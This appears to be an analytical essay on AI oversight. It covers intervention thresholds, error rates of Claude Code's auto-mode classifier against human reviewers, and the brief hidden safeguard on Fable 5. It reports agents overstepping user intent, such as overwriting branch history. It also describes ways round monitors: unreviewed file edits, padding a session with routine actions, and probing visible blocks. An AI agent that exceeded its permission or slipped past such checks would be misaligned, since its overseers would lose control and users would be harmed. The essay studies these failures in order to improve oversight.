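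Even moderate figures can lead to intervention in almost every action if the monitor is poor. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested an automated guard on 125 actions by coding agents. He counted letting through a forbidden action as 50 times as bad as sending a safe one to a human for review. Under that weighting, the best policy was to send nearly everything to the human. Turan had deliberately chosen hard cases, and he labeled two-thirds of them as needing approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, the same weighting could favor sending fewer actions to the human. Turan says that a less extreme ratio would also have changed the result.

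### Who sets the price, and who pays it

Many people would refuse to weigh their privacy against other harms. They may think that an overseer who reads their messages has wronged them, and that preventing damage to other people's databases, however severe, does not make up for it. People who do weigh such harms disagree enormously. Jellema describes a study that asked former psychiatric patients and psychiatrists about physical restraints. The typical patient thought that one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when necessary, while the typical psychiatrist thought that one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. If we put the patients' answer into Kaplan's formula, staff should be more than 99 per cent sure that restraints are necessary before using them, but with the psychiatrists' answer they need to be only 12.5 per cent sure.

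Users and overseers may differ in a similar way, since users suffer from mistaken interventions and overseers are blamed for missed dangers. Surveys may not reveal even one person's view. *Decision Theory Reasonable Doubt and Utility Erroneous Acquittals* found that jurors stated one threshold when asked directly, but their ratings of the four possible trial outcomes implied another. The paper attributes the gap to people's uncertainty about which mistake is worse.

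Supporters of the formula reply that any threshold implies a judgement about how bad a wrongful intrusion is, even if the overseer never states it. If staff may read a session only when they are at least 50 per cent sure of wrongdoing, the overseer has treated one wrongful reading as exactly as bad as the harm that a justified reading prevents. Users can at least dispute that judgement if it is explicit. This is a good argument for publishing the assumptions behind a threshold, but a less convincing answer to someone who thinks that certain intrusions should never happen, whatever the benefits. An overseer could respect that view by ruling out some uses of the logs altogether and applying the formula only to the rest.

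A further objection is that the people harmed by mistakes are often not the people who benefit. If a developer wrongly suspends a small firm, the firm loses $20,000, but the developer may lose only $500 in fees and staff time. If the developer counts only its own loss, its threshold for suspending the account in the database example falls from 33 per cent to a little over 1 per cent. A developer may also intervene too late if it would lose a valuable customer by intervening and would never have to compensate the victims of an attack.

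C and H should include everyone's losses, but the overseer estimates those losses, and its good intentions may not be enough to correct for its own interests. Requiring the developer to compensate people for wrongful suspensions would help, because the developer would then bear the firm's loss. Compensation is harder to arrange for an employee whose manager has read their private messages.

Mistakes can also fall repeatedly on the same people. The philosopher Larry Laudan proposed a lower standard of proof for defendants with a record of serious crime, because wrongly acquitting them is likely to lead to more harm. Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, agrees that this follows from Kaplan's reasoning but objects to the consequences. Police would have a stronger incentive to blame unsolved crimes on former offenders. And if a defendant's record had already made a jury 80 per cent sure of guilt,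 the jury could convict on Laudan's standard of about 70 per cent even if the rest of the evidence pointed towards innocence.

Security researchers could also be suspended for ordinary work, since their legitimate work looks like hacking. Suppose a researcher's past alarms lead an overseer to put the chance of an attack at 40 per cent before it looks at today's session. If it suspends accounts above 33 per cent, an ordinary day's work might not lower the estimate enough to prevent a suspension. Supporters can answer that a record is real evidence and that ignoring it would let some attackers through. An overseer could still use the record to decide whom to check more closely, but require evidence from the current session before suspending anyone.

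### One rule and a million actions

A threshold that is sensible for one action can work badly as a general policy. In the database example, the overseer should block a command if there is a 0.02 per cent chance that it is dangerous. If it blocks many commands at that level of risk, it will stop about 5,000 harmless ones for every dangerous one. At $8 each, the needless blocks cost $40,000, which equals the damage prevented. But the hundredth needless block may cost far more than $8 if it persuades a programmer to switch the monitor off. MIT OpenCourseWare raises the same concern about Kaplan's rule, since applying it repeatedly can affect the whole legal system in ways that no single verdict reveals.

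People also adapt to the threshold. Attackers who learn it can split a harmful job into steps that each look safe enough to pass. Honest users may give up useful work that often sets off alarms. An overseer that calculated C and H from last year's sessions would miss both effects.

Turan simulated the effect of fatigue on people who review flagged actions. He assumed that a reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. With a limit of 25 reviews, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64 per cent of the actions reduced that share to 42 per cent. More human oversight made the simulated system less safe because harmless actions used up the reviewer's attention.

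An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review let the attack succeed 40 per cent of the time once the attacker had added 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent only 26 per cent of them stopped the attack until the attacker had added about 100 harmless ones.

Supporters of the expected-harm view can accept all this and apply their calculation to the policy instead of the single action. The overseer would choose the threshold with the lowest total expected harm, after allowing for tired reviewers, users who switch the monitor off, and attackers who change their methods. It could not calculate that threshold from the facts of one case, because it would need to know how people behave under different thresholds. Turan's simulation doesn't show this, since he assumed the rate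 at which reviewers tire instead of measuring it in real people.

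## How often monitors and users recognise a dangerous action

All four views rely on someone being able to tell a dangerous action from a harmless one. If monitors can do this, an overseer can let them block actions without asking anybody, but if users are better at it, the overseer has less excuse for deciding without them. Much of the public evidence comes from Claude Code's auto mode, because Anthropic has tested the mode's reviewing model and human reviewers on the same commands.

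### How auto mode reaches a decision

Claude Code first checks whether an action needs a review. Read-only steps skip it, as do actions the user has approved in advance through a rule. In auto mode, however, Anthropic switches off rules so broad that they would let the agent run any program. Edits to files in the project folder also skip the review, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can restore them.

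Nearly all other actions go to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. These include most commands to the operating system, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this stage. If the first decision is to block, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and may then allow the action.

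The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes these because an agent might argue its way past the review, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed, and a tool result might contain an attacker's instructions. But without this material, the classifier can't tell whether an agent looked up the name of the job it wants to cancel or made it up. When Anthropic included it, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic gave the classifier only the agent's commands, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

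A blocked agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user can also clear many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the permission has to be specific. To let the agent overwrite a branch's history on the server, for example, the user has to name the branch. The classifier also enforces limits the user states, such as "don't push", but a limit can stop working if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it.

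### The results from March 2026

Anthropic published auto mode's error rates on three sets of actions. It used 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions to measure how often auto mode blocked harmless actions. To measure how often dangerous actions got through, it used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

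| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions let through | Synthetic data leaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but lets through some dangerous actions that the quick answer would have stopped.

The 17 per cent figure amounts to about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The figure may also be too low, because Anthropic's sample contains only actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to recognise. The 1,000 synthetic cases give a more precise figure, but only for one kind of danger.

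In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of changes submitted for colleagues to review), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. A user who read the agent's command carefully would know whether they had meant to ask for it. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

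### Harder cases

Auto mode does much worse when a request leaves the limits of the task unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but not the exact target or the acceptable risk. Among the 253 resulting actions that changed something, auto mode let through 81 per cent of those that went too far. More than a third of the 253 never reached the classifier because the agent made the change by editing project files. Among the 160 that did, the classifier missed 70 per cent of the dangerous actions and blocked 32 per cent of the harmless ones.

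Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. A monitor's error rate therefore depends on the kind of work it checks. The unreviewed file edits are a separate weakness. Agents naturally turned to these edits when the command they expected to use was unavailable, so an agent can get past the classifier without trying to.

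Sometimes the text of a command doesn't reveal the danger. Programmers often type "make clean" to delete temporary files, but what the command deletes depends on instructions stored in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects where the same command removes temporary files in one and the source code in the other. The researchers built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated container, records what changes, and shows the record to a model. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

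In tests where an ordinary-looking tool concealed the harm, 63 per cent of tasks ended in damage under auto mode. The share fell to 7 per cent when Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper, which does a trial run in a container. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the share fell from 15 to 10 per cent. Caper also blocked slightly fewer harmless commands. Wu and colleagues were testing their own invention, and they ran auto mode's review on an OpenAI model, so the figures show a weakness in the design but don't measure the product Anthropic sells. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, such as a sent email, so it has to cut off outside connections during the trial run.

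Anthropic's classifier did better against deliberate attacks. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and that Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the ones that had worked. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught.

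In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

### What users catch

Commands that look harmless are also a problem for users who answer permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 31 of them partly to prompts that didn't tell users what they needed to know. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever commands the script contains.

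In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number blocked only to 943.

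The product's developer ran this study, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A programmer would probably look harder at a command that threatened a year of their own work. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas the classifier typically errs by misjudging what the user meant. Testers working on somebody else's task had no special knowledge of what the user wanted. These limits probably don't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but they mean the study doesn't show whether a user would do better than the classifier on an ambiguous request, such as the one to clean up old branches.

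Real users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone does not show whether they check the prompts carefully, because careful users would approve the same share if only 3 per cent were dangerous. Anthropic compares it with the 39 per cent rejection rate for the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before starting work. The contrast suggests that people read plans more closely, although they may reject a safe plan because they want something different. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

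Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with nearly all permission checks switched off, and in 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user's settings had approved actions automatically. Even an imperfect monitor is an improvement for these users, because their agents' actions would otherwise usually go unreviewed.

Anthropic also studied harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model assessed the damage and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

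The lower rate in auto mode may partly reflect safer tasks, because users choose the mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each step himself when he works on live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work that can cause serious damage, however well users review it.

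### Better prompts and tired reviewers

Users make better decisions when a prompt explains what an action will lead to. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it. The recipient and the file name look fine, so a reviewer has to know what went into the file to spot the problem.

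The volunteers approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests when shown an ordinary prompt, 32.5 per cent when shown a full log of the agent's earlier steps, and 24.2 per cent when shown a summary of the combined consequence. The study was too small to establish that the summary was better than the log. Both were considerably better than the ordinary prompt, although the volunteers also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests.

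The volunteers still caught far more with an ordinary prompt than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had more cause for suspicion than a programmer who has just approved 50 harmless commands. Better prompts also take longer to read. The typical decision took 33 seconds with the summary and 16 with the ordinary prompt. At 100 prompts a day, a programmer would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27.

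Anthropic's testers seem to have become less attentive over a session. They caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's performance stayed level. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Still, it is some evidence that reviewers tire, as Turan assumed in his simulation. There, asking a human about every action let more danger through than asking about some, whether the simulated reviewer began to tire after 10, 25 or 50 reviews.

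Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, however, while the testers missed about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early on. Fatigue made the testers worse, but they did so poorly at the start that more rest alone would not make them reliable.

On the testers' figures, asking users less often could help them catch dangerous actions. Suppose a session has 60 actions and the last one is dangerous. If the agent asks about all of them, the user has about a 5 per cent chance of catching the dangerous one. If a monitor passes on only the ten most suspicious actions, and these include the dangerous one 90 per cent of the time, the user's chance rises to about 15 per cent. If the monitor instead blocked those ten actions without asking, it would stop the dangerous one 90 per cent of the time, but it would also block nine or ten harmless ones. Asking the user is better only if they know something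 about the action that the monitor doesn't, or if a needless block would do real damage.

Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues saved attention by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. This is a sensible shortcut for finding bugs, but a program can still pass all its tests after the agent has deleted a colleague's branch.

### What a flag is worth

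The chance that a blocked action is dangerous depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are. Anthropic reported in March that auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and missed 17 per cent of dangerous ones. At those rates, if it reviews 100,000 actions and 100 of them are dangerous, it catches 83 of the dangerous actions but also blocks about 400 harmless ones. Only about 17 per cent of the actions it blocks are dangerous.

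| How common danger is | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | about 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | about 400 | about 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 8 | about 2 | about 400 | about 2% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, catching every dangerous action would raise the classifier's precision only from 17 to 20 per cent, because the 400 false alarms would remain. Using the quick answer alone would catch about ten more dangerous actions but block about 8,000 more harmless ones.

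Nobody has published how often customers' agents actually take dangerous actions. The rate also depends on what counts as dangerous, since unwanted deletions of a few files are presumably much more common than attacks on a hospital. For serious misbehaviour, the bottom row may be closest, because OpenAI's monitor sent people only about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of trajectories.

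The number of blocks is a poor guide to how much danger a monitor has found. About 10 per cent of Gusto's sessions included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one block. If Gusto's sessions were typically that long, all of the blocks could be false alarms.

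A precision of 2 per cent is enough to justify blocking a command that could do serious damage, provided the agent can usually find another way. It might also justify a short pause that the user can end. In the earlier shared-database example, the overseer could block a command if the probability of danger was at least 0.02 per cent and pause the run if it was at least about 1 per cent, so even the bottom row passes both thresholds.

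Suspending the account in that example required a probability of about 33 per cent, which only the top row reaches. Even there, nearly a third of the suspensions would follow a false alarm. The 68 per cent is the chance that the action was dangerous, and the chance that the user meant harm could be close to zero. A flag from a classifier like this one therefore can't support a suspension for misuse without further evidence. It is also weak grounds for letting a person read the user's whole session, because if one in 1,000 actions is dangerous, about five out of six readings would start from a harmless action.

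Repeated flags do not reliably indicate a dangerous action, because false alarms are not always independent and one misunderstanding can cause several in a row. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about their systems. After three blocks, returning the decision to the user makes more sense than treating the user as a suspect.

### From code to everyday work

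On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. It added that the August figures applied only to Claude Code. They may not carry over to other work, because an office worker who sends the wrong email can't undo it by restoring an earlier version.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, for the tool that lets Claude use a web browser, advises users to stay close or return to manual approval when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. It also lists some actions that Claude may not take in any mode, such as purchases and permanent deletions. A fixed ban works without an accurate monitor or an attentive user, but it also blocks these actions when the user wants them.

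Many users of AI agents will not be programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved every action, some relied on an automatic review, and some set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

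The people who set rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, about 20 percentage points less than those who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automatic review. Most of their rules required the agent to ask, and when it asked, they usually said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The study used scripted actions, so it doesn't measure how accurate a real monitor would be on everyday tasks. But it suggests that letting users write the rules doesn't protect them if the rules keep leaving the decision to them.

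### The measurement that would settle it

In Anthropic's tester study, people and the classifier reviewed the same commands, but the work wasn't the testers' own. Anthropic's figures from real sessions came from people doing their own work, but those users had chosen which mode to use. A better study would have consenting users do their normal work and randomly assign each session to be reviewed by either the user or the monitor. In the sessions that users review, the monitor would also record what it would have done, so that researchers could compare both decisions on the same action.

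Researchers would then need to check a random sample of all actions, including unflagged ones and file edits that skip the classifier. They would ask users afterwards whether they had wanted each action, without revealing the monitor's decision, and ask the owners of any shared systems about harm to other people. They would need several judges because people disagree about which actions are dangerous. When Turan had an AI model play three kinds of reviewer, the cautious one rated 45 of 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87.

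To measure a miss rate of around 17 per cent to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 217 dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, they would have to sample about 217,000 actions at random, and if one in 10,000 is, more than two million. They could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from actions that a quick filter found suspicious, then weighting the results to match ordinary use. An outside group should choose the sample and publish the results separately for each kind of task, because a monitor that is good at stopping data leaks may still be worse than the user at knowing which code branches to delete.

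## Whether an intervention should be hidden from the user

An overseer with an accurate monitor still has to decide what to tell the user when it intervenes. Supporters of hiding interventions argue that visible ones teach attackers how to avoid the next one, and that hiding them can also spare honest users some false alarms. In June 2026 Anthropic acted on these arguments with its model Claude Fable 5, but within two days it decided this was a mistake.

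### Two days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On the same day it released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, but only to a small number of vetted partners. Three of Fable's new safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's output). When a classifier detected a request in one of these areas, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

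A fourth safeguard covered the development of frontier language models, such as designing the chips or computing systems that train them. For this work, Anthropic planned to keep the user on Fable 5 but make the model less effective. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, quotes the original system card passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic said it could make the model less effective by changing the instructions it receives, adjusting its internal calculations as it works, or applying a small amount of extra training. It expected little other change in behaviour and wrote that Claude would still respond helpfully.

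Anthropic imposed the restriction because Fable might speed up rivals who were building equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. The company's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but such terms mainly restrain companies that intend to follow them.

The safeguard would have affected only an estimated 0.03 per cent of traffic, but Anthropic expected the effect to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations used Claude about as much as everyone else, the safeguard would have weakened Claude's answers to roughly 30 per cent of their requests. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, as companies that build AI probably are.

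The announcement was also easy to miss. In its launch post, Anthropic listed the three visible safeguards and promised to tell users whenever one took effect, but left out the fourth, hidden one. Anyone who read only the post would have concluded that users would always be told when a safeguard affected Fable's responses.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected reactions to the limits. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quoted Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, who felt Anthropic was claiming that nobody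 else could be trusted to do AI research.

Howard's and Brown's complaints would apply equally to an open refusal, but other critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters were frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic had not built the same kind for AI research. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* said Anthropic could legitimately keep rivals from building frontier models with Fable, but that doing so secretly was a serious mistake.

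Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it from users. In the statement Willison quotes, it called invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why. According to the revised system card, Claude's apps now send flagged requests to an Opus model and show the user which model that is. Developers using the API receive a refusal with a reason and a category, unless they have chosen to have another model answer.

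The silent version ran for about three days at most. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users after the US government placed export controls on them on 12 June. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Nobody outside the company had time to learn much about how the safeguard behaved.

### What a visible block gives away

When an overseer blocks a request openly, the user learns that the monitor flagged it. An honest user may reword the request or give up, but an attacker can change it slightly and try again, and a program can repeat this many times. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* mentions an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, that relies on knowing which attempts the classifiers flag. If the overseer instead makes the answer slightly worse without saying so, the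 attacker doesn't get that signal.

Anthropic's second reason was that invisible safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Its later account of the cybersecurity classifiers helps explain why. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that an attacker who finds a minor trick may get those requests through but not the dangerous ones. A safeguard may need less of this safety margin if attackers can't tell when it has caught them, so the overseer can interfere with fewer innocent users.

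An overseer might have to choose between a few hidden errors and many visible ones. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens the answers to 10 requests a day, and a visible one wrongly diverts 110 requests. The hidden safeguard is better for honest users only if a hidden error harms them less than 11 times as much as a visible one. A visible error might take up ten minutes of a researcher's time while she tries another model. If a hidden error leads her to build on a bad answer for a week before finding the fault, she loses more than 200 times as much time. Many hidden errors would do less damage, because she would see that the answer was poor and ask again.

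*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic, if silent safeguards protect so well, didn't use them against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where misuse seems more dangerous. Anthropic used visible safeguards in those areas, and reported in the system card that its cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. A visible safeguard can apparently be strong if the overseer accepts enough false alarms.

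It is also uncertain how long a serious adversary would take to notice a hidden intervention. One reader of the essay argued that a Chinese developer would recognise the weakened answers within a few hours. Another replied that someone who had never seen the model's full ability in this area would have nothing to compare them with.

Whether to hide a safeguard depends partly on how much it weakens the model. Suppose Fable normally solves 80 per cent of a rival company's test problems, but only 60 per cent when weakened. If the company can compare the two versions fairly, it needs to test each on about 80 problems to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the weakened model still solves 75 per cent, the company needs about 1,100 problems for each version. A safeguard that seriously holds a rival back is therefore easier for that rival to detect. A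 doctoral student with a single training script couldn't detect either drop, so hiding the safeguard may mislead honest users for longer than the companies it is meant to stop.

An overseer can also make probing harder without misleading anyone. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for some refusals, even when the model has produced no output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. This makes it expensive to try thousands of times. Honest users also pay for the classifier's mistakes, although they at least know what they are paying for.

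### Whether openness caused more false alarms

Anthropic warned in its statement that visible safeguards are easier to get around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. Willison left out the last two paragraphs, which contain this warning, but the forum user frb reproduced them in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. A spokesperson told Goldman, more cautiously, that users "may experience" more false positives.

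The prediction is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it came true. Anthropic gave no error rate for either version of the safeguard in its statement. The 0.03 per cent figure is the share of all traffic that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect, including correct interventions. Even if every intervention had been a mistake, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to only three harmless requests in 10,000. So it could have had very few false positives, as Anthropic claimed, and still been wrong about most of the people it affected.

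According to Anthropic's help page, as of September 2026 the company's false positive rates were lowest for frontier model development, biology and distillation. That counts against the idea that making the frontier model development safeguard visible had made it unusually error-prone. But the comparison is with safeguards for other subjects, not with the silent version from June, so the rate could still have risen.

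Users met more false alarms in July because Anthropic introduced a new classifier after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In September, Anthropic reported that the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5.1, the next version, caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. The cybersecurity safeguards had always been visible to users, so neither change shows the effect of ending silent interventions.

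A comment below *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes what may have been a false alarm after the change. The reader asked Fable to check and repair the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and the request went to Opus 4.8 instead. The result was good, and the reader wrote that they would not have known about the switch without the notice. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows why users can't be relied on to detect hidden interventions.

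### How silence affects other answers

Users can't complain about interventions they don't know about, so an overseer that hides them loses a way to find its errors. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* says users' complaints about earlier, visible safeguards made Anthropic's classifiers more precise. When Anthropic made the new safeguard visible, it also told users how to report a mistaken flag.

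Hiding an intervention also affects how the user handles requests that the overseer leaves alone. Suppose a researcher works close to the boundary of frontier development, and a safeguard weakens the answers to 50 of her next 1,000 requests. If half of the weakened answers and 10 per cent of the normal ones are bad, she receives 25 bad answers that were weakened and 95 that weren't. The safeguard was involved in about one bad answer in five, but she can't tell which. She may rewrite a sound question, blame the safeguard for her own mistake, or stop using the agent.

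Most users would have much less reason for suspicion. If the safeguard affects only 0.03 per cent of someone's requests, then under the same assumptions it causes about one bad answer in 670. But people don't know how close they are to the boundary. The essay reports that hardly any of the safety researchers its author had spoken to could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, which made them extremely hesitant to use Fable.

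An agent's user may not have supplied the material that triggers the safeguard. The current classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and content from connected services. An agent that opens a report on chip design while preparing a market summary could trigger one. The user then sees a notice and can look for the cause. Without the notice, they would have no reason to connect a poor summary with the report.

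Hidden interventions also create a problem for outside researchers, whose published conclusions depend on knowing what they tested. Anthropic's own results show how much an intervention can affect a score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88 per cent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent. In 20.9 per cent of Fable's trials, a visible safeguard switched the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. Anthropic could report this because the switches were recorded. If the same safeguards had silently weakened Fable instead, an outside tester would have found it slightly less capable without knowing why.

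The error would be more serious if the tester wanted to know whether Fable could help build frontier models. The safeguard would reduce the ability being tested, so the tester might understate how dangerous the underlying model is. A safety researcher might also abandon a useful training method because the agent had implemented it badly.

Finally, users can't see a silent safeguard expand. A company could start with a few chip-design tasks and gradually add ordinary academic work, and customers would notice only that the model seemed to be getting worse. Anthropic's published examples changed after June. The original passage mentioned the systems that carry out a model's initial training, while the help page lists writing low-level software for certain unusual chips. Both lists give only examples, so the safeguard's reach may not have changed. With visible switches, researchers who use those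 chips can at least find out whether the safeguard affects their work by asking Claude for help.

### The rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had caused a milder version of the same problem in February 2026, when it began rerouting suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex requests to GPT-5.2. Most versions of the product could not show a notice until later, and some users whom OpenAI had wrongly flagged found out when they saw the other model's name in their logs.

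Those users could find out because OpenAI had replaced one model with another and recorded the change. In Anthropic's original design, the user stayed on Fable 5, so a log of the model's name would have been accurate but would not have revealed the intervention. OpenAI had also said that it was days away from adding messages to the remaining versions, which suggests that the notice was unfinished and that OpenAI was not relying on secrecy as a defence.

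This makes OpenAI's conduct easier to defend, but it did not help anyone who relied on GPT-5.2's work before the notices arrived. An overseer that plans to tell users about an intervention can avoid this problem by finishing the notice before the intervention starts, or by refusing the flagged requests until the notice is ready.

### Public rules and secret cases

In his 1795 essay on perpetual peace, Immanuel Kant proposed a test that philosophers call the publicity principle. An action that affects other people's rights is unjust if the principle behind it could not be made public. One sign is that the plan would fail as soon as it was announced. Another is that announcing it would inevitably make everyone resist, because it threatens them all with injustice.

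An authority may need to keep a particular action secret and still be able to defend in public the rule that permits the secrecy. David Luban, a philosopher of law, separated these levels of publicity in a 1996 essay on the publicity principle. Without that distinction, the test would seem to rule out every unmarked police car. A city can announce that it inspects restaurants without warning, explain why, and let voters object, while keeping only the date of each visit secret.

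On this reading, both AI companies seem to pass, since each published its rule and hid only individual cases from the user. Publishing Anthropic's rule also did not defeat its purpose, because a rival who knew that Fable sometimes held back would still not know whether it had done so on a particular request.

Anthropic did less well on the second sign, because resistance came within hours. Kant did not mean that every unpopular rule is unjust, and competitors have selfish reasons to dislike a rule that slows them down. Lambert's reaction is more telling, because the rule threatened Lambert's own work and Lambert still accepted that Anthropic was entitled to impose visible restrictions. Once Anthropic had to justify the silence in public, it abandoned the silence and kept the restriction. The launch post also counts against Anthropic, because a rule is hardly public if the main announcement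 gives readers the opposite impression.

OpenAI's rule passes more easily. OpenAI could publish both the rule and each use of it, as it set out to do, and still pursue its aim of keeping its strongest model away from hackers.

Passing the test proves less than failing it. Kant warned that a party with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide its principles, since it can carry them out whatever people think. Similarly, a developer whose customers have no good alternative could announce very harsh terms. The city's inspections are also easier to accept because a restaurant owner learns the result, can appeal, and can vote against the officials who ordered them, while Fable's users would have known the rule but had none of these safeguards.

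### Hiding a block and faking an effort

Some ways of staying silent mislead users much more than others. Suppose an agent is about to upload a spreadsheet for a supplier and the overseer stops it. If the agent reports only that the upload failed, the user doesn't know why, but does know that the supplier hasn't received the file and can send it another way. The overseer has withheld its reasons, which European law generally forbids when an online host restricts a user's content, but it hasn't misled the user about whether the file was sent.

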